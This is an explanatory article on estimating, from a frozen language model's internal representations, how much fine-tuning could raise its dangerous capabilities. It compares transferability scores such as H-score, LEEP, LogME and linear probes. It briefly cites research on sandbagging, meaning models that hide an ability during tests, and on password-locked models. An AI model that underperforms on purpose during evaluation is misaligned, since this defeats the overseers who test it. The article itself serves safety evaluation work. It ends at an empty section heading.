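# Forecasting from a model's representations what fine-tuning could unlock

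## The gap between what a model shows and what fine-tuning could bring out

Developers and government institutes test language models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests usually measure the model as it stands. But someone who holds its weights (the numbers that determine what the model does) can train it further, which is called fine-tuning, and a little of this often raises the score. Forecasting from representations is the attempt to estimate that rise before anyone fine-tunes the model, by measuring what it computes internally.

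### Pretraining, representations and fine-tuning

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the data. The developer splits text into trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. If that is right, it helps explain how a short period of later training can change a score substantially, since much of what the task needs may already be in the weights.

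At each layer, a model computes a vector, often several thousand numbers long, for every token in the text. A final step turns the last layer's vectors into probabilities for the next token. These vectors are the model's representations, and they can carry information that never reaches the output. For example, a model might compute something in a middle layer that separates working code from broken code, and still write broken code. An evaluator can record the vectors by running text through a frozen model, one whose weights don't change.

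Fine-tuning updates a pretrained model's weights, usually with far less data than pretraining used. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects prompts with good answers and raises the probability that the model gives to those answers, token by token. Reinforcement learning doesn't need good answers in advance. The model writes its own attempts, a grader (such as a program that runs the model's code) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

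Training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning can both miss an ability that the model has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, point out that a model may need too many demonstrations, or what it learns from them may not carry over to new problems. Reinforcement learning can fail for lack of exploration, because if the model never produces a good attempt, there is nothing to reinforce.

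Either method can change all the weights or only a small added set. The usual technique for the small set is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The trainer keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adjusts only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the model uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With $B$ at 4,096 by 8 and $A$ at 8 by 4,096, the trainer adjusts 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in $W$. This saves a lot of memory but restricts what the update can do. The rank, here 8, is one of many settings that can affect how much a fine-tuning run achieves.

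### The elicitation gap

The demonstrated capability of a model is the score it reaches on a task as tested, without further training for that task. Its elicitable capability is the best score the same model could reach after fine-tuning within a stated budget of data, compute and skill. The elicitation gap is the second minus the first. Write $S(m,t)$ for the score of model $m$ on task $t$, and $P(b)$ for all the fine-tuning procedures that a budget $b$ allows, including the procedure of doing nothing. Then

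$$G(m,t,b) = \max_{p \in P(b)} S(p(m),t) - S(m,t)$$

where $p(m)$ is the model that procedure $p$ makes out of $m$.

The gap $G$ depends on the model, the task and the fine-tuning budget, so "the gap of this model" leaves out two of its three arguments. Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of a set of chemistry questions correctly. Fine-tuning on a hundred examples over a weekend might raise that to 45 per cent, and ten thousand examples over a month might raise it to 70. Spending the same month on a spelling test that the model already passes would gain nothing. A larger budget can't shrink the gap, because it allows everything a smaller one does. The gap also can't fall below zero, because the actor can always choose not to fine-tune.

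An actual fine-tuning run, on the other hand, can easily make a model worse. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports a case in which the limit on answer length determined whether fine-tuning appeared to help or hurt. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about nine billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. With a limit of 192 tokens per answer, the model's score rose from 1.0 before fine-tuning to 14.0 after, but with a limit of 768 tokens it fell from 24.0 to 14.5. The shorter limit had cut off the original model's reasoning, but it hardly affected the fine-tuned model, whose answers were brief. The test conditions therefore have to count as part of the task $t$ and stay the same before and after fine-tuning, because otherwise some of the "gap" is just a bad starting measurement.

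The number of examples isn't enough to define the budget either, because the result also depends on the skill of whoever does the fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with a method that changes far fewer weights, on models that hide an ability during tests (sandbagging). On a 24-billion-weight Mistral model, the narrower method recovered more of the ability from four demonstrations than full fine-tuning did from sixteen. Someone who knew only the standard technique, full fine-tuning, would have measured a smaller gap even with four times the data.

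The right value of $b$ depends on who is doing the fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious actors differ in technical ability, subject knowledge and access to computing power. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests setting $b$ in practice by using a red team as a stand-in for the adversary. A team of a hundred full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try the same thing. But no developer can assemble a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community. That matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the budget of the people working on them keeps growing after release.

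Some related terms differ in scope from elicitable capability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model "exhibits" a capability if it gives good answers across the task, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A reasonable prompt could ask for the manner of a professional translator, but couldn't include a French dictionary. Their definition deliberately excludes what only fine-tuning could bring out, so elicitable capability is broader. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses the still broader term "post-training enhancements", which also covers changes to how people use a model that leave its weights unchanged. The AI Security Institute likens the gains from elicitation, under which it lists better prompts, tools and surrounding software, to those from five to twenty times more training compute. $G$ excludes the gains from such changes because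 it counts only fine-tuning. It also doesn't separate fine-tuning that surfaces a latent ability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one, a distinction that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to make precise.

### Why forecast instead of fine-tuning

The obvious alternative to forecasting is to fine-tune the model and test it. There is a strong case for doing this with one model and one task. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

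Estimating the $\max$ in the formula takes many runs because an evaluator wants the best procedure that anybody with the budget could find, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. Fine-tuning runs differ in learning rate, number of steps, algorithm and, very importantly, training data, and Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive. Testing ten settings on thirty tasks at twenty checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) would take 6,000 runs for a single model, and there are thousands of open-weight models. Few developers do even a small part of this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release. Ordinary commercial users have a milder version of the same problem. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (2026),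 from Microsoft, aims to identify what a training set lacks before anyone pays for "an expensive fine-tuning run", though it inspects the data and not the model's representations.

Evaluators also have little time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, lists fine-tuning among the techniques for a full evaluation and calls for evaluators to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. It gives 20 business days as an example of an adequate period for most risks. It also calls for lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, which would hardly leave time for a full round of fine-tuning. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers have often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. *Delaying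 Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers pull checkpoints throughout training and test each for a fixed period, 10 days at first and possibly 90 later, before wider use inside the company. Each added checkpoint would be another gap to estimate. Running a few thousand examples through a frozen model is quick compared with fine-tuning, and the European Commission's text already lists access to activations, another word for representations, as something evaluators should get where appropriate.

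To test how good a model could become at designing a pathogen, someone also has to write or collect expert demonstrations of pathogen design for it to train on. If the experiment succeeds, it produces a model that is good at the task, and both the model and the demonstrations are worth stealing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, count the freedom to train for dangerous capabilities as an advantage that evaluators can have over attackers, but only if security keeps the weights from leaking.

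Forecasting reduces this hazard but doesn't remove it. Measurements on a frozen model generally still need a labelled sample of the task, but a list of questions with an answer key is probably less dangerous than a set of worked protocols, and the process doesn't produce a newly dangerous model. However, Barnett and Thiergart observe that there are no examples to train on for abilities beyond what people can do, or for kinds of attack nobody has thought of. Forecasts of these would therefore lack labelled examples too.

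### Four different forecasts

"Predicting performance after fine-tuning" can mean at least four things, and a method may be good at one of them and useless for another.

A company choosing among five models wants to know which will score highest after fine-tuning. That model may have only a small gap between its scores before and after. For example, a model that goes from 78 to 80 per cent beats one that goes from 20 to 60. An evaluator with a single model and a long list of tasks needs to know which tasks will improve most, so that she can use her few fine-tuning runs on those. For this she only has to rank the tasks by the size of their gaps. If she also wants to know how large a gap is, say 10 to 15 points for a given budget, the method has to predict it in the units of the test and get it about right.

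The last question is what level of capability the model cannot exceed, whatever anyone does within the budget. It is by far the hardest question, and rules that require precautions at a capability threshold depend on the answer. No number of failed runs can prove a proposed limit, because a single success would refute it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has elicited everything a model can do. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of one class of flaw. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and 100 per cent with several.

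Redwood Research is more hopeful about limits on what a particular human adversary could achieve, which it treats as a comparison of labour and skill. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that for misuse only the capabilities that humans can elicit count, so the two positions are closer than they look. Including $b$ in the definition at least makes a limit for a stated adversary meaningful. But researchers have to check any forecast against real fine-tuning runs, and each run gives the best score that somebody found, which may be well below the maximum. A method that fits those runs perfectly could therefore still put the limit too low.

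### Pearson correlation and Kendall's tau

To test a forecasting method, researchers compute its scores for a set of models or tasks, fine-tune them all, and compare. Much of the evidence comes down to one of two statistics. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For scores $x_i$ and results $y_i$, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

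and it runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) to 1 (a perfect rising one). Kendall's tau is a rank correlation, which means that it looks only at order. Take every pair of items and ask whether the one with the higher score also has the higher result. If $n_+$ pairs agree and $n_-$ disagree, then for $n$ items without ties

$$\tau = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n(n-1)/2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect ordering and −1 for a reversed one.

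Suppose a method gives three models scores of 1, 2 and 3, and they reach 40, 41 and 80 per cent after fine-tuning. The scores put the models in the right order, so tau is 1, although the scores rise in equal steps while the results rise by 1 point and then by 39. The Pearson correlation is also high, at 0.88, but the best straight line through these points predicts 54 per cent for the model that reached 41.

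The two statistics can also respond very differently to a small change. Swapping the first two results, so that the models reach 41, 40 and 80, lowers Pearson correlation only from 0.88 to 0.85 but lowers tau from 1 to 0.33. Neither statistic is very reliable with so few models, because an uninformative score would put three models in the right order one time in six.

A forecast can have a Pearson correlation of 1 with the results and still be inaccurate. Predictions of 40, 50 and 60 correlate perfectly with results of 60, 70 and 80, but each is 20 points too low. Neither Pearson correlation nor tau tests a forecast of the gap when it is computed on final scores. If the earlier models that reached 40, 41 and 80 had started from 38, 20 and 79, their gaps would be 2, 21 and 1, and the scores that ranked their final results perfectly would have a tau of −0.33 with those gaps.

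## How transferability scores are computed from a frozen model

Most methods for forecasting the results of fine-tuning come from work on image classifiers, where a developer may have dozens of pretrained models and must choose which to fine-tune for a new task. She can compute a transferability score for each model using only the frozen model and a labelled sample of the task. *Transferability Metrics for Object Detection* (2023) describes the leading scores as measures of how compatible a model's features (representations) are with the task's labels.

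The evaluator runs each of $n$ labelled examples through the frozen model once and keeps a vector of $D$ numbers, usually from the next-to-last layer. Stacking the vectors gives a matrix $F$ with $n$ rows and $D$ columns, and the labels form a list $y$. Many scores can be computed from $F$ and $y$ alone. With a language model, the evaluator also has to choose a layer and a way to get one vector from the tokens, such as taking the last token's vector or averaging over all tokens. For a model with 32 layers, those two options alone give 64 versions of $F$ for the same task.

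An image classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector, and a head, the final layer, which turns that vector into probabilities for the labels. A task with new labels needs a new head. The developer can train only the head, which *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) calls head retraining, or train both parts, which it calls fine-tuning. Nearly every score estimates how well head retraining would work, and researchers use that estimate to forecast how well fine-tuning would work.

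### H-score

Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, propose a score that is high when the classes lie far apart compared with the overall spread of the features:

$$H = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_f^{-1}\,\Sigma_z)$$

Here $\Sigma_f$ is the covariance matrix of the features, which shows how much each feature varies and how they vary together. $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance matrix computed after replacing each example's feature vector with the mean vector of its class. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

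With a single feature, $H$ is the variance of the class means divided by the total variance. Suppose the feature is 1 and 2 for two examples of class A, and 5 and 6 for two of class B. The total variance is 4.25. Replacing each value with its class mean (1.5 or 5.5) leaves a variance of 4, so $H$ is 0.94. If class A had values 1 and 5, and class B had 2 and 6, the class means would be 3 and 4, and $H$ would fall to 0.06.

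Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma_f$ prevents redundant features from counting twice. Adding a copy of the first feature would double the raw separation between the classes, but $H$ would stay at 0.94. The highest possible value of $H$ is the number of classes minus one.

Bao and colleagues derive the formula, with some approximations, from the lowest loss that a classifier could reach using the features. *PACTran* (2022) points out that the derivation assumes the statistical dependence between inputs and labels is weak, and that the result is optimal for a least-squares objective, which developers rarely use for classification. Bao and colleagues say that the score has its exact meaning only if the newly trained layers are linear.

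In practice, the H-score also becomes uninformative when the examples don't outnumber the features. Some linear function of the features can then usually fit any labels, even random ones, and $H$ reaches its maximum. An evaluator with 500 yes-or-no questions and 4,096 features would get $H = 1$ from almost any model. *Newer is not always better* (Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2021) demonstrated the instability on synthetic data with ten classes and 1,000 features, half of them noise. The score from a small sample could be about 75 times its value on a million examples.

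Their remedy is to mix the estimated covariance matrix with a much simpler one:

$$H_\alpha=\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_\alpha^{-1}(1-\alpha)\Sigma_z\big),\qquad \Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\Sigma_f+\alpha\sigma I$$

where $\sigma$ is the average variance of the features and $I$ is the identity matrix. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the original score. A noisier sample calls for a larger $\alpha$, and a formula estimates the best value from the data. Ibrahim and colleagues also project the features of every model down to the same number of dimensions before comparing models, because the original numbers differ a lot, for example 1,024 for the image model MobileNet and 4,096 for VGG19.

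### LEEP

LEEP (log expected empirical prediction) uses the old head. Suppose a model can tell cats from trucks, and the new task is to say whether a photo shows something alive. The old labels carry information about the new ones, and LEEP measures how much.

First, the evaluator runs the new photos through the model and records the probability $\theta(x_i)_z$ it assigns to each old label $z$ for each photo $x_i$. Suppose that for four photos the probabilities of "cat" and "truck" are (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.9), and that the new labels are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

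Next, she estimates how often each new label $y$ goes with each old one:

$$\hat P(y,z)=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\theta(x_i)_z,\qquad \hat P(y\mid z)=\frac{\hat P(y,z)}{\hat P(z)}$$

The total probability of "cat" over the four photos is 2.0, of which 1.7 comes from photos with label 1. So $\hat P(1\mid\text{cat})$ is 1.7/2.0, or 0.85, and $\hat P(0\mid\text{cat})$ is 0.15. For "truck" the two values are reversed.

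These estimates define a simple classifier, which predicts the new label by way of the old ones. LEEP is the average logarithm of the probability that this classifier gives to the correct label:

$$\text{LEEP}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\Big(\sum_z\hat P(y_i\mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\Big)$$

The probability is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78 for the first photo and 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71 for the second. By symmetry, it is 0.71 for the third and 0.78 for the fourth. The average of the natural logarithms of these four probabilities is about −0.295.

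A score of −0.295 means that the typical probability the simple classifier gives to the correct label (the geometric mean) is 0.74. The score is not an accuracy. The classifier's accuracy is already 100 per cent, because it gives the correct label more than half the probability on all four photos. Nobody has trained the model itself on the new task, and the score doesn't measure how well a trained version would do on other photos.

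LEEP scores are also hard to compare across tasks. If the old labels carry no information about the new ones, the score is minus the entropy of the new labels, where entropy measures how unpredictable they are. That is −0.69 for two equally common labels and −2.30 for ten. For two labels that split 90 to 10, it is −0.33, so a useless model would score almost as well on this lopsided task as the model in the example did on a balanced one. Ibrahim and colleagues identified both effects, class count and imbalance, and warn that choosing tasks by LEEP will probably favor those with the fewest classes. They recommend testing such scores against relative accuracy when tasks differ in this way. An evaluator who wants to rank many tasks for one model could also add the entropy back, so that a useless model scores roughly zero on every task.

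LEEP needs a model that already sorts its inputs into a fixed set of labels. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists pretrained language models among those LEEP can't handle. A variant called N-LEEP avoids this requirement by discarding the classification head, grouping the feature vectors into clusters, and using each example's cluster memberships in place of the model's original labels.

### LogME and TransRate

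You and colleagues start from the most common way of adding a head, which is to put a linear layer on top of the features. The obvious score would be how well the best linear layer fits the labels. But with enough features there is always some layer that fits, so they average over all possible layers instead of picking the best one. The result is the evidence, a standard quantity in Bayesian statistics:

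$$p(y\mid F,\alpha,\beta)=\int p(w\mid\alpha)\,p(y\mid F,w,\beta)\,dw$$

The weights $w$ of the linear layer are normally distributed around zero with variance $1/\alpha$, and each label is $w^\top f_i$ plus normal noise with variance $1/\beta$. The evidence is the probability of the labels averaged over this distribution of $w$, so it is higher when many settings of $w$ predict the labels reasonably well than when only one particular setting does, even if that setting fits perfectly.

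The integral has an exact solution. With $A=\alpha I+\beta F^\top F$ and $m=\beta A^{-1}F^\top y$ (the most probable weights), its logarithm is

$$\frac n2\log\beta+\frac D2\log\alpha-\frac n2\log 2\pi-\frac\beta2\lVert Fm-y\rVert^2-\frac\alpha2m^\top m-\frac12\log|A|$$

The squared term penalises a poor fit and $m^\top m$ penalises large weights. The $\log\alpha$ and $\log|A|$ terms together penalise a fit that depends on setting the weights precisely. The evaluator starts with a guess for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, computes $A$ and $m$, updates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by a fixed rule to raise the evidence, and repeats. Kaichao You and colleagues found that three rounds were enough. Dividing the final value by $n$ gives LogME, the logarithm of maximum evidence.

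All this assumes the label is a number. For a task with $K$ classes, You et al. make a list of zeros and ones for each class, treat each list as a separate numerical task, and average the $K$ results. This is convenient but not very natural, since a normal distribution around 1 is an odd description of a label that can only be 0 or 1.

A LogME score can't be interpreted without other models' scores on the same task. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) gives the example of a model that scores 1 on CIFAR-100, a task with 100 classes of small images, which could be good or bad. The paper instead proposes an upper bound on the loss after transfer, so a value of 1 means that the average loss will be below 1.

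TransRate, which Huang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*, designed partly for comparing layers, estimates the mutual information between features and labels. That is how much knowing an example's label reduces the uncertainty about its features. Measuring this directly is hopeless for large vectors, because cutting each of $D$ features into ten bins would give $10^D$ cells to fill. Huang and colleagues use the coding rate, roughly the number of bits that it takes to store the features with an error of at most $\epsilon$:

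$$R(Z,\epsilon)=\frac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{1}{n\epsilon}ZZ^\top\Big)$$

$$\text{TransRate}=R(Z,\epsilon)-\sum_c\frac{n_c}{n}R(Z^c,\epsilon)$$

The columns of $Z$ are the features with their overall mean subtracted, and $Z^c$ contains only the columns for the $n_c$ examples of class $c$. The first term is large if the features are diverse, and the second is small if the features within each class are compact.

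The H-score and TransRate both measure class separation, but they do so differently and can disagree completely. Take one feature, with two examples of class A at 1 and two of class B at −1. The H-score is 1, the maximum for two classes, but TransRate is zero because each class has the same coding rate as the whole set. Now take two features, with class A at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and class B at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The H-score is zero because both class means are at the origin, but TransRate is positive. In effect, the H-score responds to differences between class means, while TransRate responds to classes lying along different directions from the origin. Such complete disagreement is presumably rare with thousands of features.

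*Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys dozens of transferability scores and reports little consensus on which is most reliable. It advises choosing a score based on its assumptions, because studies with different models and tasks have reached conflicting conclusions.

### Nearest neighbours and linear probes

A much simpler approach is to test the features on examples with known labels. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, split the labelled training examples 80/20. For each example in the smaller part, they find the 200 most similar examples in the larger part, measured by the angle between feature vectors, and use those neighbours' labels to predict its label. The score is the share of correct predictions. This method requires no training, and in their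 image experiments it forecast results better than the 23 existing measures they tried.

They found that the number of neighbours made little difference, but it would matter for many safety evaluations. With 300 labelled questions, for example, the larger part of the split has only 240, so with 200 neighbours each answer would depend on nearly all 240 questions.

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the same features. For a yes-or-no label, the evaluator fits a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

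$$p(\text{yes}\mid f)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top f+b)}}$$

is high for the examples labelled yes and low for the others, and then tests the probe on examples that she held back. This is the same operation as head retraining. A probe therefore measures directly what LEEP, LogME and the H-score approximate by formula, at the price of a little training and some choices about how to do it.

The results of all these methods come on different scales.

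| Score | What it uses | Value if the features are useless | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-score | features and labels | about 0, given enough examples | number of classes minus 1 |
| LEEP | old head's probabilities and labels | minus the entropy of the labels | 0 |
| LogME | features and labels | depends on the task | no fixed limit |
| TransRate | features and labels | about 0 | depends on $\epsilon$ |
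| Nearest neighbours, linear probe | features and labels, with some examples held back | share of the commonest label | 100 per cent |

Nearest neighbours and probes at least give an accuracy, but it is the accuracy of a small classifier on frozen features, which gives little evidence of what the model itself can do with the information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) show how large the difference can be. They asked three vision-language models for a one-word answer to whether an image contained some object, then trained linear probes on the models' internal vectors. On synthetic scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, the probes recovered almost everything with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of background objects, which the question hadn't mentioned. The main exception was the object's position in the image.

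None of that information was necessary for the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model uses it. They also cite earlier work in which a model's middle layers held the true answer while its output was false. An evaluator looking for hidden capabilities would want to find such cases, but a probe can't distinguish them from cases where the model has information it could never turn into a good answer.

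In the earlier example, a probe could separate working code from broken code in a model that writes only broken code. A little fine-tuning might connect that distinction to the model's output, so that it starts to write working code. Or the model might represent only some surface feature of working code and still lack the ability to produce it.

A partial remedy is to change the internal vectors along the direction that the probe found, while the model is running, and check whether the output changes. This shows whether the model uses the information now, but not whether a fine-tuned version would learn to. The probe may also have learned the task from its own training examples, with little help from the pretrained model. A general check from Sorkhei and colleagues would help here. It computes the score for a copy of the network with random weights as well and looks at the difference.

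A failed linear probe isn't conclusive either, because the features may still determine the class completely. If class A lies at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and class B at (0, 1) and (0, −1), for example, no linear probe can classify more than three of the four points correctly.

### Scores that imitate training

*Implicit Modeling for Transferability Estimation of Vision Foundation Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls scores like LEEP and LogME static because they describe the features as they are before fine-tuning. Dynamic scores estimate where fine-tuning would move the features or the outputs. Two earlier dynamic scores, SFDA and PED, use linear transformations of the features to move the classes further apart, then measure how well a classifier performs on the transformed features.

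Hu, Li and colleagues object in *LEAD* that fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the labels, and doesn't directly pull classes apart. Their score therefore follows the outputs rather than class separation, using the neural tangent kernel.

A training step on one example also changes the model's outputs on others, and the kernel measures by how much. Write $F(x;\theta)$ for the outputs on example $x$ of a model with weights $\theta$. These outputs are logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. The kernel for two examples is

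$$\Phi(x,x')=\nabla_\theta F(x;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta F(x';\theta)^\top$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\theta F$ lists how each output responds to a small change in each weight. If $\Phi(x,x')$ is large, a step that corrects the output on $x'$ also moves the output on $x$ a lot. If it is zero, the step leaves $x$ alone.

With learning rate $\eta$ and loss $L$, one step of gradient descent changes the outputs by about $-\eta\,\Phi\,\frac{dL}{dF}$. Treating the many small steps as continuous movement gives

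$$\frac{dF_t}{dt}=-\eta\,\Phi\,\frac{dL}{dF_t}$$

Normally this doesn't help much, because $\Phi$ changes along with the weights. But in a network with infinitely wide layers, $\Phi$ stays constant throughout training. Hu and colleagues can then write down where the outputs will be at time $t$ without any training:

$$F_t=(I-e^{-\eta\Phi t})\,Y+e^{-\eta\Phi t}F_0$$

Here $Y$ contains the correct labels as zeros and ones, and $F_0$ contains the initial outputs. The forecast is a mixture of $F_0$ and $Y$, and the kernel determines how fast it moves from $F_0$ to $Y$.

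Real networks aren't infinitely wide, so Hu and colleagues take 64 examples of each class, compute the kernel at the initial weights, and average its eigenvalues into a single speed $\lambda$ for that class. They then replace $\Phi$ with $\lambda$ in the equation for each example. Since a new head would start out random, they get $F_0$ from a simple classifier fitted to the features. The score comes from the loss of the forecast outputs.

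An example shows what this adds to a static score. Suppose the correct output for a photo is 1. One model starts at 0.4 and learns slowly, with $\eta\lambda t=0.25$, while another starts at 0.2 and learns faster, with $\eta\lambda t=1$. Under the formula, the first reaches 0.53 and the second reaches 0.71, so the second overtakes the first despite its lower starting output. The extra computation takes little time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, extracting the features took 420 seconds, fitting the simple classifier took 42 seconds and computing the kernels took 3 seconds.

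Using such a score to forecast what a model could achieve has two problems. The formula for $F_t$ is the exact solution for squared-error loss, where $\frac{dL}{dF}$ is $F-Y$. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, whose gradient has a different form, so for them the formula is an approximation even at infinite width. More seriously, as $t$ grows, the forecast outputs approach the correct labels for every model with a positive $\lambda$, regardless of what it learned in pretraining. When Hu and colleagues raised $t$ to ten times their default, the forecasts for all the models were so close to perfect that the score could hardly rank them. LEAD essentially compares how quickly models would fit the sample, and its equation does not include a level at which a model stops improving.

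PED can fail in a similar way with little data. Hu and colleagues report that with two or five examples per class, it separated the classes completely for every model and gave all the models the same score.

Zheng and colleagues try to make the simulation depend more on the individual model. For each pair of model and task, they train a small added module that learns to move the features towards artificial cluster centres, one for each class. They process the data in small batches to reduce computation, and want the method to suit newer architectures and tasks such as outlining objects. They chose well-separated centres because modern models usually end up separating the classes of their training data, but this choice again assumes that fine-tuning will succeed.

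### What the theory guarantees

The formal results are mostly about frozen features. Nguyen and colleagues prove that LEEP can't exceed the average log-likelihood (the average logarithm of the probability of the correct label) of the best retrained head, provided that the allowed heads include LEEP's own simple classifier. One can extend this by a step. Fine-tuning may leave the feature extractor as it is, so the best fine-tuned model fits the sample at least as well as the best retrained head:

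$$\text{LEEP}\;\le\;\text{best retrained head}\;\le\;\text{best fine-tuned model}$$

A good LEEP score therefore guarantees a minimum fit to the sample, but not to new examples. A bad score doesn't rule out a good fit, so it can't show that a model is unable to become dangerous. That would require an upper bound on performance, and LEEP gives only a lower bound. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* has the same limitation, because its upper bound on the loss is a lower bound on performance.

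TransRate comes with an approximate upper bound on log-likelihood for tasks whose classes are equally common. Huang and colleagues define transferability as the performance of the fine-tuned extractor, but they substitute the frozen extractor because getting the fine-tuned one requires training. The bound therefore applies to the frozen extractor, and the log-likelihood after fine-tuning can exceed it.

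A simple change to the extractor can let a linear head classify the four points that defeat a linear probe. Squaring both features sends class A to (1, 0) and class B to (0, 1), so the head gets every point right, even though the original features have an H-score of zero. *Occam's model* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) makes the general point that small changes to the features during fine-tuning can have a big effect on accuracy, so fitting a classifier to the frozen features can mislead. It proposes two scores for how close the features are to being easy to classify. One adds up the average distances between examples of different classes, and the other uses how much the mixture of labels among an example's neighbours varies across the data. Doubling every feature doubles the distance score, so the models' features need to be on a common scale. Neither score gives a limit on what fine-tuning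 could do.

These scores also don't account for the fine-tuning budget, so a model's LEEP or LogME score is the same whether the adversary has a weekend or a year to train it. Kaichao You and colleagues argue that this is acceptable for choosing models because sophisticated training methods raise performance without usually changing which model does best, and they cite results on three datasets with four sample sizes. Even if they are right, this only supports using the scores to rank models. The size of the gap still depends on the training method, as with the Mistral model that hid an ability during tests, and these scores can't reflect that. LEAD has a time $t$ that could in principle represent the amount of training, but Hu and colleagues fix it at one value for all models.

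Even a perfect forecast of final performance isn't enough to forecast the elicitation gap, which also depends on how well the model does the task before fine-tuning. Sorkhei and colleagues consider a "relative transfer performance", but this measures the benefit of pretraining, by comparing a fine-tuned pretrained model with the same network trained from random weights. A model that already did the task perfectly before fine-tuning could have a huge benefit of this kind and no elicitation gap.

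### Open-ended tasks and missing labels

Most of the formulas can't be computed without a class label for each example. Photos sorted into 100 classes have such labels, but planning a cyberattack has no fixed list of answers, an attempt may run to thousands of tokens, and several quite different attempts may succeed.

LogME can use numbers instead of classes, so the easiest extension is probably to have experts grade written attempts from 0 to 10 and compute the evidence for the grades. But the features would come from a model reading attempts, so the score would measure how well those features reflect quality. A model that can recognise a good plan may still be unable to write one, and the probe for working code has the same limitation.

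Another approach cuts the output into small pieces and treats each as a classification problem. Bao and colleagues did this for tasks whose output is an image, such as a map of the distance to each point in a scene. They grouped the pixel values into 16 colours, computed the H-score for every pixel, and averaged the scores. For text, this would mean treating each next token as a class, which gives tens of thousands of classes, most with very few examples. It would also weight every token equally, even though one wrong command can ruin an otherwise perfect attack. A newer score for generative language models uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a representation as a small number of active features.

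Some measures don't need labels. Fréchet inception distance, for example, which Sorkhei and colleagues include in their comparison, measures how far the features of the new data lie from those of the pretraining data. But Huang and colleagues note that pretraining data is often too large or too private to use. The distance also depends only on the inputs, so two tasks with the same questions and different answers would get the same score.

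Evaluators can also compute scores on a safer task that seems to need similar skills, such as ordinary chemistry questions in place of questions about weapons. This avoids handling hazardous labels, but the resulting forecast is for ordinary chemistry. Whether it carries over to weapons questions depends on how much the required skills overlap, which is hard to check without the hazardous data.

Transferability is also harder to score on tasks with many steps, because what a model sees at each step depends on what it did earlier. If a frozen model trying to break into a network always fails at step three, its own attempts contain no examples of step four. The evaluator can feed it records of someone else's successful attack and extract features from those. But a fine-tuned model would make its own choices and reach situations that aren't in the records, and the extracted features may be of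 little use in predicting how it would handle them.

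## Tests of the scores on image and text classifiers

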